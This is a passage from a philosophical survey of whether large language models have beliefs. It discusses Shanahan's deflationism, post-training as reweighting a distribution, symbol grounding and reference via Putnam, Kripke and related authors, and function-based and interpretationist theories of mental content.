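In the 2022 paper, Shanahan wrote that a bare model knows nothing because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he regretted sentences like this one, which had led people to think he was making a metaphysical claim about what models *really* are. He was following the later Wittgenstein, who studied how people use words. When he says that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means roughly that "belief" is not always the right word for what lies behind a model's statement,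 even if it would be if a person said the same thing.

Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations in which people can find out how things are. For example, someone wants to know whether a pot across the room is full of water, and another person walks over, looks inside and reports back. Ruth's drive to the river to look at the bridge is another example. We talk about beliefs to make sense of creatures whose behaviour changes with what they find out. A bare model is a "completely passive entity", a mathematical function that does nothing until someone builds it into something else, so calling its states beliefs takes the word too far from its original use. A chat assistant at least does something, and it is natural to say that ChatGPT thinks you wrote a paper you have never heard of, but it can't go and look in the pot. We need less and less caution in using the word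 as we add images, tools and finally a body.

This view is more plausible than a flat denial, and it is hard to refute because it draws no sharp line. It also makes the charge of a category mistake less convincing. If "believes" fits better by degrees as systems become more capable, then applying it to the least capable ones looks like a poor fit rather than a category mistake, such as asking how heavy Tuesday is. A word's original use also doesn't settle how we should use it now. "Computer", for example, once meant a person who did calculations. Shanahan himself allowed in 2022 that living with these systems might change what people mean by "believes".

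Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from ordinary usage. They take the fact that many people readily ascribe beliefs to chatbots as some evidence about what the concept of belief covers. This evidence can be overturned, as it would be for someone taken in by ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. But they think anyone who departs a long way from ordinary usage should give a reason.

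### From the goal of training to what the network does

Most objections concern steps 1 and 2. Millière and Buckner warn against the redescription fallacy, which involves two mistakes. The first is forgetting that most models go through post-training, which optimises them for something other than predicting text. The second is treating the training goal as a full description of what the trained network does.

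Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate the second mistake with an investor who cares only about her returns. She uses her beliefs about companies to maximise profit, so it would be silly to conclude that she has none because maximising profit is all she does. Similarly, a network that has to continue thousands of biographies, quizzes and news reports might predict them better if it kept track of what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make the same point with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, yet people track the truth about some things.

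This defeats Shanahan's claim that nothing in the network's inner workings could respond to whether the text it predicts is true, because that doesn't follow from the task of predicting text. But the investor is only an analogy, and nobody doubted that she had beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that selection sometimes does not favour accurate beliefs, or even favours having no beliefs. For example, if one response works well enough in all circumstances, a creature may gain nothing by finding out which circumstances it is in. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, and researchers have since looked for models of the world inside predictors.

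Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just". They argue that if we are going to be that reductive, we could equally say that the network just multiplies numbers. We call it a token predictor because training adjusted those numbers to make it good at predicting tokens. By the same reasoning, further training to answer questions makes it a question answerer. They compare this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after its makers added colours and moulds. WD-40, by contrast, is still only a water displacer on this view, even though people use it as a lubricant, because its makers designed it to displace water and have hardly changed it since.

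They also think that "just predicting tokens" explains too little. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and a model trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why the first can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't help with whisking an egg. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues add that explaining behavior by prediction need not rule out explaining it by belief. A neuroscientist could explain Ruth's detour by describing her neurons, but that would not show that she had no belief about the bridge.

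These arguments show that "it only predicts tokens" is a bad reason to deny that a model has beliefs, but they give much less reason to think it has any. We could explain the difference between the baseball and baking models by what they were trained on, without mentioning beliefs, and the Play-Doh argument doesn't apply to a model that has had no post-training. Shanahan has accepted part of the criticism and now says he should have written that many intelligent tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it.

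*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) sets out a better argument for his conclusion. Suppose that a network trained only on text does represent the world, and that this helps it to predict text. A belief is defective if it is false, but an imagining isn't. The job of the network's states is to help match the training text. If a simpler but false picture of the world matched the text better, the states that made up this picture would be doing their job perfectly. So the network's states aren't beliefs, even if most of them happen to be true.

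The investor analogy doesn't refute this version, which already allows that truth can be a useful means. But evolution raises a problem for it. Our capacity for belief presumably spread because it helped our ancestors to reproduce, and a comforting falsehood might sometimes have done that better than the truth. If truth can still be the standard for human beliefs, it is unclear why the prediction of text should prevent it from being the standard for a network's states. A part can have its own function while serving a further end. Hearts evolved because they helped animals to survive, but a heart that doesn't pump is defective even if a machine keeps the patient alive. A defender of Shanahan would have to explain why nothing in a text-trained network could have the function of tracking the truth.

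### The argument from knowledge

Some people think there is a much quicker way to show that language models have beliefs. They argue that models know a lot, for example that Paris is the capital of France, and that knowing something entails believing it.

Hofweber and colleagues reject this argument as too simple. We can learn things from a dictionary, or learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. That people come to know things by using a model doesn't show that the model knows them. Shanahan makes a similar comparison with an encyclopedia. He accepts that a model "encodes" knowledge, including everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia contains, but considers "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" a figure of speech.

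The comparison with an encyclopedia is imperfect because an encyclopedia does nothing with its entries, while the information in a network affects its output, including answers to questions nobody had written down before. That makes a network more like Williams's machine, which gathered information, drew conclusions and printed them. But Williams thought this machine had knowledge without belief, so he would have rejected the premise that knowing entails believing. The argument works only if there is a kind of knowledge that entails belief and that reliable right answers can establish. Reliable answers show that a model has knowledge in Williams's weak sense. Whether it also has knowledge in the stronger sense depends on whether it has beliefs, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

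### How much post-training changes

Shanahan anticipated the reply that chatbots are no longer pure text predictors. He thought post-training made little difference, because the result is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, only "slightly skewed". He imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump. A model trained only on text might continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment as often as with a crude insult. After human raters have rewarded neutral answers, it continues with "well-known politician". In effect, we are now asking which words that raters would approve of are likely to come next, rather than just which words are likely to come next.

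There is a mathematical version of this idea. Reward training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the distribution that such training aims at:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here π₀(x) is the probability the original model gives to a text x, r(x) is the reward for that text, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. So the ideal result is the original model's distribution, reweighted by reward.

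The size of the skew depends on β and the rewards. Suppose the original model gives the compliment and the insult a probability of 49% each and the neutral answer 2%, and raters give the neutral answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. The neutral answer's probability rises to about 5% if β is 1, about 75% if β is 0.2, and more than 99% if β is 0.1. With suitable rewards, the formula can turn any distribution into any other, as long as the original gave every text some probability. Calling a model a skewed distribution over text therefore tells us very little about what it can do.

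Shanahan was writing about human ratings, but developers now also use rewards that depend on whether an answer is correct. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such rewards became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the model writes some reasoning and a final answer, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't.

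His description fits these models badly. In his terms, we would now be asking which words *that lead to the right answer* are likely to come next. In the case of Neil Armstrong and Frodo, the task of predicting text left out whether the answer was right. Hofweber and colleagues argue that when training rewards truthfulness, truth can become part of what a network's states are for, so that the states can be beliefs. They worry that human raters can reward only what they themselves believe. An automatic checker partly avoids this problem, but someone still has to supply the right answers. If the council's list still wrongly shows the bridge as closed on Friday, a checker that uses the list will reward a false answer. The reward also depends only on the final answer, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out, so it doesn't directly favour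 true statements in the reasoning.

Researchers disagree about whether reward training creates new abilities. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that text-trained models already sometimes backtrack and check their work. It also cites an experiment in which Karan and Du "sharpened" a model's distribution without further training, by raising the probability of each text to a power. With a power of four, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. Sharpening did about as well as reward training on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. However, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents theory and experiments suggesting that reward training can combine simple steps into long solutions that were absent from the original model.

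Neither result supports step 1 much. If reward training creates new abilities, it does more than slightly skew a distribution. If it only brings out existing abilities, "skewed" may be a fair description, but then the original text predictor could already do some mathematical reasoning. That is a good reason not to infer what a network can do from the task it was trained on.

### What depends on passivity and access to the world

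Steps 1 and 2 depend on the training objective, but steps 3 and 4 do not. Developers could train a network only on carefully checked facts about roads, reward it only for true answers, then freeze its weights and give it no way to receive news. Even if everyone agreed that its states are *supposed* to be true, it could not find out on Friday that the bridge had reopened. A network trained only to predict text, on the other hand, could control a robot that drives to the river, looks at the bridge and corrects what it said earlier. Everything Shanahan wrote about the network's training would still be true, but the robot as a whole would come much closer to meeting his condition for belief.

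The two remaining complaints, about passivity and access, are also separate. Ruth is passive when she is asleep, but she still believes the bridge is closed, because of what she would do if she woke up. Someone could say the same about a bare network, since it would produce answers if we put it in a conversation loop. Shanahan could reply that Ruth can wake up on her own, while the network needs someone to build the rest of the system. It isn't obvious why this difference should matter so much for belief, though it explains why he prefers to talk about the whole system.

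Access to the world also comes in degrees. A bare network can't see the bridge, but if someone adds the council's reopening notice to its input, the probability of "open" is likely to rise. The notice is both text and evidence about the bridge. Shanahan would say that the network responds to it only as text, but the fact that the network can't see the bridge isn't enough to show this.

His condition also applies only to beliefs about the world we share. He thought it was harder to say whether language models can reason than whether they have beliefs, because logic works the same way whatever its subject, so a lack of access to the world is no objection. Much the same seems true of arithmetic, since we can work out that 17 × 23 = 391 without observing the world. If a network has learned to do such calculations from checked answers, the objection about its training no longer applies and the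 objection about access hardly does. The case against its believing that 17 × 23 = 391 would then have to rest almost entirely on its passivity.

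## Views on which belief needs a link to the things it is about

A system can work out that 17 × 23 = 391 without any contact with its surroundings, but a belief that a bridge is closed has to be about a bridge. Many philosophers think this requires some connection, usually causal, between the believer and the bridge. *Reference* is the relation between a word or inner state and what it stands for, and *grounding* is whatever connects the two, beyond the word's relations to other words. Language models have processed a great deal of writing about bridges without encountering one, and philosophers disagree about whether that writing provides a sufficient connection.

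### The ant and the talking machine

Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) begins with an ant crawling across a patch of sand and, by chance, tracing a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam denies that the ant has drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and did not mean to depict anything. A person could see the line as a picture of Churchill, but likeness alone doesn't make it one. The printed name "Winston Churchill" refers to the man without looking like him, but the same letters would refer to nobody if the ant had traced them by chance.

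Putnam then describes a machine that can keep up a typed conversation about apples, fields and steeples as well as any person. It has no eyes, ears or hands, and could not recognise an apple placed in front of it. People have what Putnam calls *language entry rules*, which take them from experience to words, such as from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple". They also have *language exit rules*, which take them from words to actions other than speech, such as from saying "I'm going to buy some apples" to walking to the shop. The machine has only rules that lead from words to more words. Putnam says that two of these machines, if connected, would go on exchanging sentences even if the rest of the world disappeared. He concludes that their talk is no more about apples than the ant's line is about Churchill.

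Putnam also considered the obvious reply that a causal chain runs from apples to the machine, because its designers had seen apples. He thought this chain was too weak, mainly because the machine is completely insensitive to whether apples still exist. But people can be insensitive in the same way. The prisoner with a stack of old newspapers could talk about apples for years after the last one had rotted, and his words would still refer to apples. Unlike the machine, though, he once had entry and exit rules for them. The thought experiment in which the world vanishes shows that the machines aren't keeping track of apples, but it is less clear that their words were never about apples.

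Putnam uses the machine to introduce his best-known argument, about brains that have always lived in a vat, where a computer feeds them their experiences. He argued that their word "tree" would not refer to trees, because their use of the word has no causal connection to any tree. The argument relies on *semantic externalism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* defines as the view that what a person's sentences and mental states mean depends on the surroundings that cause them.

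### Dictionaries and cryptograms

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its usual name, the *symbol grounding problem*. He illustrated it with someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to more strings, so she never learns what any of them stands for. Harnad proposed tying some basic words to a system's ability to sort the things it senses. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from a definition.

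Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models face the same difficulty. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. These vectors are more informative than a dictionary, but they still only relate words to other words.

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that enough text might reveal its own meaning. He heard Putnam present his ant example in a lecture, apparently with President Carter in place of Churchill, and wrote to him about it in 1979. McCarthy suspected that the puzzle arose from asking what a symbol represents apart from any system of symbols. He argued that a few marks can have many readings, but a long sequence almost never does. He compared this with codebreaking, and said he knew of no cryptogram with two lengthy solutions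 when the key was substantially shorter than the message.

Claude Shannon had worked out the mathematics behind this in 1949. Suppose that a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, so it takes about 88 bits of information to pick out the right one. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that it carries only about 1.5, and the remaining 3.2 bits per letter help to rule out wrong keys. After n letters, the expected number of wrong keys that still produce readable English is roughly

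2^(88 − 3.2n)

This is extremely large for a ten-letter message, falls below 1 at about 28 letters, and is about one in a trillion at 40. Language models train on trillions of words.

The difficulty with McCarthy's codebreaking comparison is that a codebreaker already knows English, so she can recognise a wrong key and knows what "apple" refers to once she has recovered the word. Harnad made the same point about scholars who decipher dead languages. They start with a language of their own and plenty of experience of the world, while a network starts with neither. For the comparison to work, the solution would have to be the world itself, and the key would have to match words with things.

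It may be possible to match words to things using the patterns in text, because the world has a structure and people's descriptions partly reflect it. In an experiment described by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Patel and Pavlick showed the language model GPT-3 how some colour words correspond to numerical codes for mixtures of red, green and blue. The model then did well at giving codes for colour words it had not been shown, so its vectors for these words must have been arranged somewhat as the colours are. McCarthy's condition on the length of the key also helps with a worry Putnam developed, that we can always reinterpret a language by shuffling which things its words refer to and adjusting everything else to match. Such reinterpretations exist, but most would need a key about as long as the text.

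However, another of Putnam's thought experiments suggests that structure alone can't always determine what words refer to. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is another compound, XYZ, rather than H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets could have written exactly the same books, but "water" would have referred to H₂O in ours and XYZ in theirs. No codebreaker could discover this difference from the books, however long they were.

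Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that reference matters less than people think. As Millière and Buckner report their view, the meaning of a word lies in the relations between the concept it expresses and other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although nobody can point to a perpetual motion machine. Text is full of evidence about how concepts are related, so a language model could learn what these words mean from text alone.

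The proposal is most persuasive for such words, and for logical words like "and". But Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern as "and", with current flowing out only if it flows in at both inputs. The pattern amounts to the word "and" only if the things it joins are claims, and they deny that a model's outputs are claims. The proposal also faces the problem of holism. If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, any change of mind threatens to change the meaning of every concept. The proposal is clearly insufficient for Ruth's belief. A bridge in another county could have the same kind of pier, the same kind of crack and an equally cautious council. Her belief is about this bridge because this is the one she drives to.

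### Words with histories

Putnam's work on meaning also provides an argument that language models can refer. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives the example of Luke, a logic student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. He reads a single sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and texts it to a friend. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. But it is false about Peano, so Luke's word "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though Luke has never met him, couldn't tell him from Gödel, and has only one substantial belief about him, which fits Gödel better.

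The philosopher Saul Kripke explained such cases by the history of a name. People give a thing its name, and others learn the name from them and pass it on. Luke's use of "Peano" refers to the man who was originally given that name. The meaning of other words depends on experts. Putnam's example was a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches. If he points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he has said something false, so "beech" must still mean beeches when he uses it.

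Mandelkern and Linzen think this undermines the argument that language models have access only to the forms of words, from which nobody could recover what they refer to. A model's training text consists of words that people used to talk about things, and the words have that history whether or not the model can recover it. Suppose a model trained on Luke's sentence goes on to produce it. On their view, what matters is whether the model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to him. It doesn't need any experience of Peano, since Luke has none either. They leave open whether models belong to such a community, but they think models look much more like Luke than like ants. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes how things in the world shape what people do, which shapes their language, which shapes the training data, which shapes the network's parameters and so its outputs.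 It calls the resulting reference derivative, because its source is still what people do.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with the imagined case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They expect most people would say that Izzy refers to Peano. He seems no better off than Putnam's brains in a vat, except that the text on his screen comes from people who have contact with trees and mathematicians. The case is a good reply to the view that a thinker needs senses to refer. It is a weaker analogy for a language model, because we picture Izzy as a person who badly wants to get out, and so we never doubt that he has thoughts for his words to express.

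### Whether a speaker must intend to refer

On Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for her pet aardvark, she breaks the chain linking her use of the name to Napoleon. Gary Ostertag (2025) uses this condition to challenge the claim that language models inherit reference, since it is unclear whether they can intend anything.

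Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be a very thin one, since small children use names successfully but could not say anything coherent about reference or speech communities. Millière and Buckner summarise two views that go further. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention. Kripke wanted to make sure that later uses of a name continue earlier ones, and a system built to reproduce the patterns in its training text does this without intending to. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement and holds that purely mechanical repetition can pass on a name. Koch's suggestion seems enough for "Peano", since a language model would normally write about Peano the aardvark only if something in its input had introduced that use of the name.

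Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that intentions do much more than keep a chain unbroken. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they take her to mean the cricket bat. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though all her listeners had adopted a reading that made the sentence true. Pronouns and words like "tall" work similarly. "Malik is quite tall" may be true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general.

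They add that no word has a meaning in itself. In Britain a "boot" can be part of a car, while in Canada it is footwear, and a speaker's states of mind help determine which convention she is using. These states needn't be explicit. It is enough that Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and that one of them led her to say "bat". They argue that language models lack even this. The process that cuts text into tokens does not follow the boundaries between meaningful units, and the network gives "bat" the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so it has no indication that its vectors stand for words.

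The claim about vectors is true only of the first step. Millière and Buckner explain that a word's vector starts out generic, and each layer of the network revises it based on the other words. After a few layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves has a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket, which affects what the network predicts next. This might amount to having two concepts. If the point about proteins counted against the network, it would seem to count against brains too, since nerve cells also pass on electrical pulses that aren't labelled as sound or light.

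The argument is stronger for words whose reference changes with the occasion. If a bare predictor produces "The bridge is closed" from an empty prompt, the history of the word "bridge" may connect it with bridges, but no history picks out a particular bridge. There seems to be no fact about which bridge the sentence is about, and so none about whether it is true. In a conversation, the user usually settles this by asking about a particular bridge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a model might piggyback on a user's words in this way.

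They hold that a model's outputs have only *ersatz meaning*, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. This pretence can be useful. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", she will assume that "bat" means the animal and so learn something true.

### Old words in new sentences, and new names

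In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the term *bibliotechnism* for the view that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and are cultural technologies like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. On this view, any meaning in a model's outputs must derive from its training text, just as a photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare although the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald ask how far this comparison holds.

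But models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald start with a simpler program that picks single words at random from a body of text. Each word still refers, as a photocopied word does. If the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", however, they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, like sand that the wind has blown into letters. A modern language model, by contrast, is sensitive to whether its training text is *intelligible*, meaning that someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. The model produces sensible text or gibberish depending on which it was trained on. They think this sensitivity provides the "glue" that holds the borrowed words together in a meaningful sentence. This matters for belief because what someone believes is a whole proposition, not just a name.

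Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the model is actually sensitive to statistics. If a community had a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and its members wrote exactly the same texts as we do, a network trained on those texts would end up with exactly the same weights. They probably wouldn't write the same texts, for roughly McCarthy's reasons. Even if they did, the result would not be so damaging, because a photocopier would also make identical copies of a book in either language, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies keep the meaning of the original. They can still say that a photocopier leaves its text unchanged, whereas a language model rearranges it. Lederman and Mahowald's account of the glue tries to deal with this difference.

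Lederman and Mahowald themselves see a bigger problem for bibliotechnism, the *novel reference problem*. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for this person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training text, because nobody there had called him that.

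They consider four places where human intentions might have given the new name its reference, and reject or doubt all of them.

- Human raters reward good answers in post-training, but models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful.
- The model's creators might have intended its words to refer. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the very same model to measure the probability of sentences, it would be odd if only the first model's new names referred.
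- The user might have intended the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But the same prompt could have come from a random process.
- Readers might give the name its reference by how they understand it. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising answer, but it risks giving meaning to far too much. If a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before it rained, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not be an English word.

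Their preferred solution is that models may have the intentions that naming requires, in the undemanding sense used by interpretationism. On this view, a system has a belief or intention if ascribing it to the system predicts the system's behaviour well enough.

The Robespierre case is less clear than it looks, because the description also roughly fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. A person who invents such a riddle has usually chosen the answer first. An experimenter could test whether a model has done the same by stopping its text at the same point many times and asking who Marion Starlight is. If the answers varied, it would be hard to argue that the name had referred to Robespierre all along.

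Lederman and Mahowald's other example avoids this problem. They suggest asking a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters, give its parts new names, and then describe the picture using those names. These parts are text, so the model can both respond to them and change them. It therefore has something like Putnam's entry and exit rules for a picture made of text.

### How an inner state gets its content

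Belief is an inner state, so a believer needs inner states with content, meaning states that are about something. The history of a system's words can make them refer to things, but it doesn't guarantee that the system has such states. A photocopied page, for example, can refer to Shakespeare even though nothing inside the photocopier is about him. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers who try to explain content in scientific terms have largely agreed that the state must carry information about something and that the system must use that information. Most also appeal to the state's function to explain how it can be wrong.

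Fred Dretske defined information strictly in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Given certain background conditions, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes its probability 1. Take the frog again, and suppose that flies cause 95 of every hundred firings of its brain cells and bees the other 5. Then

P(fly | firing) = 0.95
P(fly or bee | firing) = 1

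On the strict definition, the firing carries only the information that there is a fly or a bee, so the firing can't be wrong. We could lower the threshold to 0.9, but then the content would change whenever more bees moved in around the pond. Looking at how the frog uses the information doesn't help either, because it snaps at both flies and bees.

The frog's history does distinguish flies from bees. The frog has these cells today because its ancestors' cells fired at flies often enough to help them catch flies and leave more offspring. Catching bees did not help them. So the cells' function is to signal flies, just as a heart's function is to pump blood. When they fire at a bee, they fail to perform that function, and the frog makes an error. The frog can make an error without having the concept of error, which is why these theories are much less demanding than Davidson's.

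Dretske later adopted a view of this kind and held that learning, as well as evolution, can give a state its function. Ruth Millikan, who developed a theory of functions in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), put more weight on how a state is used. For her, a state's content depends on what must be true for its use to succeed in the way that explains why it evolved. This doesn't have to be true often. A beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn others, and the slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving for cover only helps when there is danger.

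These theories don't settle whether the frog's state is about flies, food, or any small dark moving thing. In the last case, the frog's response to the bee is not an error. The theories also make content depend on the past, which many people find strange. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. On a purely historical theory, the copy's states would at first be about nothing. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained network, the trained network's states could likewise have content while its duplicate's had none. With billions of weights, this will never happen in practice, but the theory still implies that researchers can't establish what a network's states are about by examining the network alone, because they also have to know how it was trained.

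### What training could select for

Training does for a network what evolution did for the frog, because it strengthens whatever internal states help with the task. The training text also carries information about the world, since people often write about what they have seen. But Patrick Butlin (2021) argued that the task of predicting the next token is not suited to giving those states the function of tracking anything outside the text. Hofweber and colleagues' argument supports this, since a false picture of the world would work perfectly well for prediction if it matched the text. Mandelkern and Linzen report that Butlin nevertheless thought externalism supports reference for chatbots, though not for bare language models.

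Coelho Mollo and Millière think that post-training can supply the missing function. Suppose that one of a network's internal states tends to occur when the input suggests that a bridge is closed, and that this state makes the answer "closed" more likely. Human raters check the answers and reward the accurate ones. The training program then strengthens the state because it contributed to answers that were right about bridges, rather than because it helped to match a text. After enough of this training, the state has the function of tracking whether bridges are closed. If it occurs when the bridge in question is open, it misrepresents the bridge, just as the frog's state misrepresents the bee.

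Lederman and Mahowald object that models without human feedback also produce meaningful text. Their objection concerns words and doesn't directly affect this argument about inner states. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière had already allowed that some models could achieve reference in limited domains without human feedback.

Hofweber and colleagues point out that raters can reward only what they themselves believe. This raises a more serious worry, that the state's function may be to track the raters' beliefs and not the bridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the raters' beliefs depend on the bridge, but so do the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text. If a connection through other people's beliefs is enough in post-training, it is hard to see why it could never be enough in text prediction, at least where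 the text consists mainly of honest reports. The difference seems to be one of degree, since raters judging accuracy are trying to reward true answers, while the training text also includes novels, jokes and advertisements. Experiments are needed to find out whether text prediction alone produces states that track the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Senses and a body are not necessary because a network trained on text can have states with the right information and the right history. To argue that they are not sufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the *sensorigraph*, that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. Engineers fit it to millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This network would have far richer data than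 a language model, but it would still be predicting the next item in a record of other people's lives, without direct contact with what those people saw.

The example counts against the idea that adding pictures and sounds to the training data is enough. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a body is enough, because the network has only recordings of what other people saw and heard, and no senses of its own. The case against that second idea has to rest on the theory of function. If engineers attached a camera to a network that had never learned to use one, the camera's signals would carry information about the bridge but have no content for the network. Most robots learn to use their cameras, so they have both the connection and the history.

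### Reference without belief

All these accounts make a link to the world fairly easy to get, but none makes it sufficient for belief. The sign on the approach road says that the bridge is closed. It refers to a particular bridge, has a clear content, and is false on Friday, but it doesn't believe anything. Mandelkern and Linzen argue only that a model's *words* may refer, which they distinguish from the model itself referring. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that models know what they mean or have any conception of truth.

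States with the function of tracking the world come closer to belief than a sign does, because they can be wrong by the system's own standards, not just a reader's. But hoping and imagining can have the same content as believing. A chat assistant can use the same internal state to tell a user that a bridge is closed and to write a story in which it is closed. If the bridge is open, the answer is mistaken but the story isn't. The state's connection to the bridge is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what the system does with the content.

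Luke's case supports the same view. Reading one false sentence about Peano was enough to give him a belief about Peano, although he knew nothing else about the man. It was enough because Luke already had many beliefs and was used to taking what he read to be true. A photocopier could copy the same sentence and preserve its reference to Peano without forming a belief.

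## Views on which belief is a pattern in behaviour or an inner state

Perhaps a system needs only to use content in the right way to believe it, if that is what separates believing from merely copying. Some philosophers hold that a system believes a bridge is closed if it behaves, across enough situations, as something with that belief would. Others also require an internal state that plays the role of a belief. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, calls theories of the first kind shallow and theories of the second kind deep. Neither kind requires a believer to understand that it could be wrong, as Davidson did, or to be able to check the facts by observation.

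### The thermostat and the intentional stance

In a 1979 paper, *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy argued that even a thermostat has beliefs. It can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. McCarthy knew that nobody needs to talk this way to understand thermostats, but he chose the example because it is simple enough to show clearly what ascribing a belief involves. As Lederman and Mahowald quote him, an ascription is legitimate if it gives the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine. By these criteria, ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but not very useful.

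The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made prediction central to his account of belief. He distinguished three *stances* we can take towards a thing whose behaviour we want to predict. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the thing will work as its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do what makes sense given both. Ruth has driven past the sign, so she ought to believe the bridge is closed. She wants to get to work, so we predict that she will take the long way round. We can predict this without knowing anything about her brain, though we can't predict how fast she will drive.

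The only practical way for an opponent to predict a chess computer's moves is to take the intentional stance, which means asking what the computer wants to capture and what it expects him to do. He can't calculate what its circuits will do, and knowing that its makers built it to play chess isn't enough to predict its next move. Dennett concluded that anything is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour.

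Dennett added a rule of parsimony, that we shouldn't ascribe beliefs more specific than the predictions require. Frankish explains it with the thermostat, which can't tell a room from anything else and would behave the same way if someone attached it to a fish tank. At most, then, it believes that the something is too something. Dennett thought that giving it more ways to find out about the room, and more things to do about it, would gradually narrow down what its states could be about.

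### What interpretationism requires

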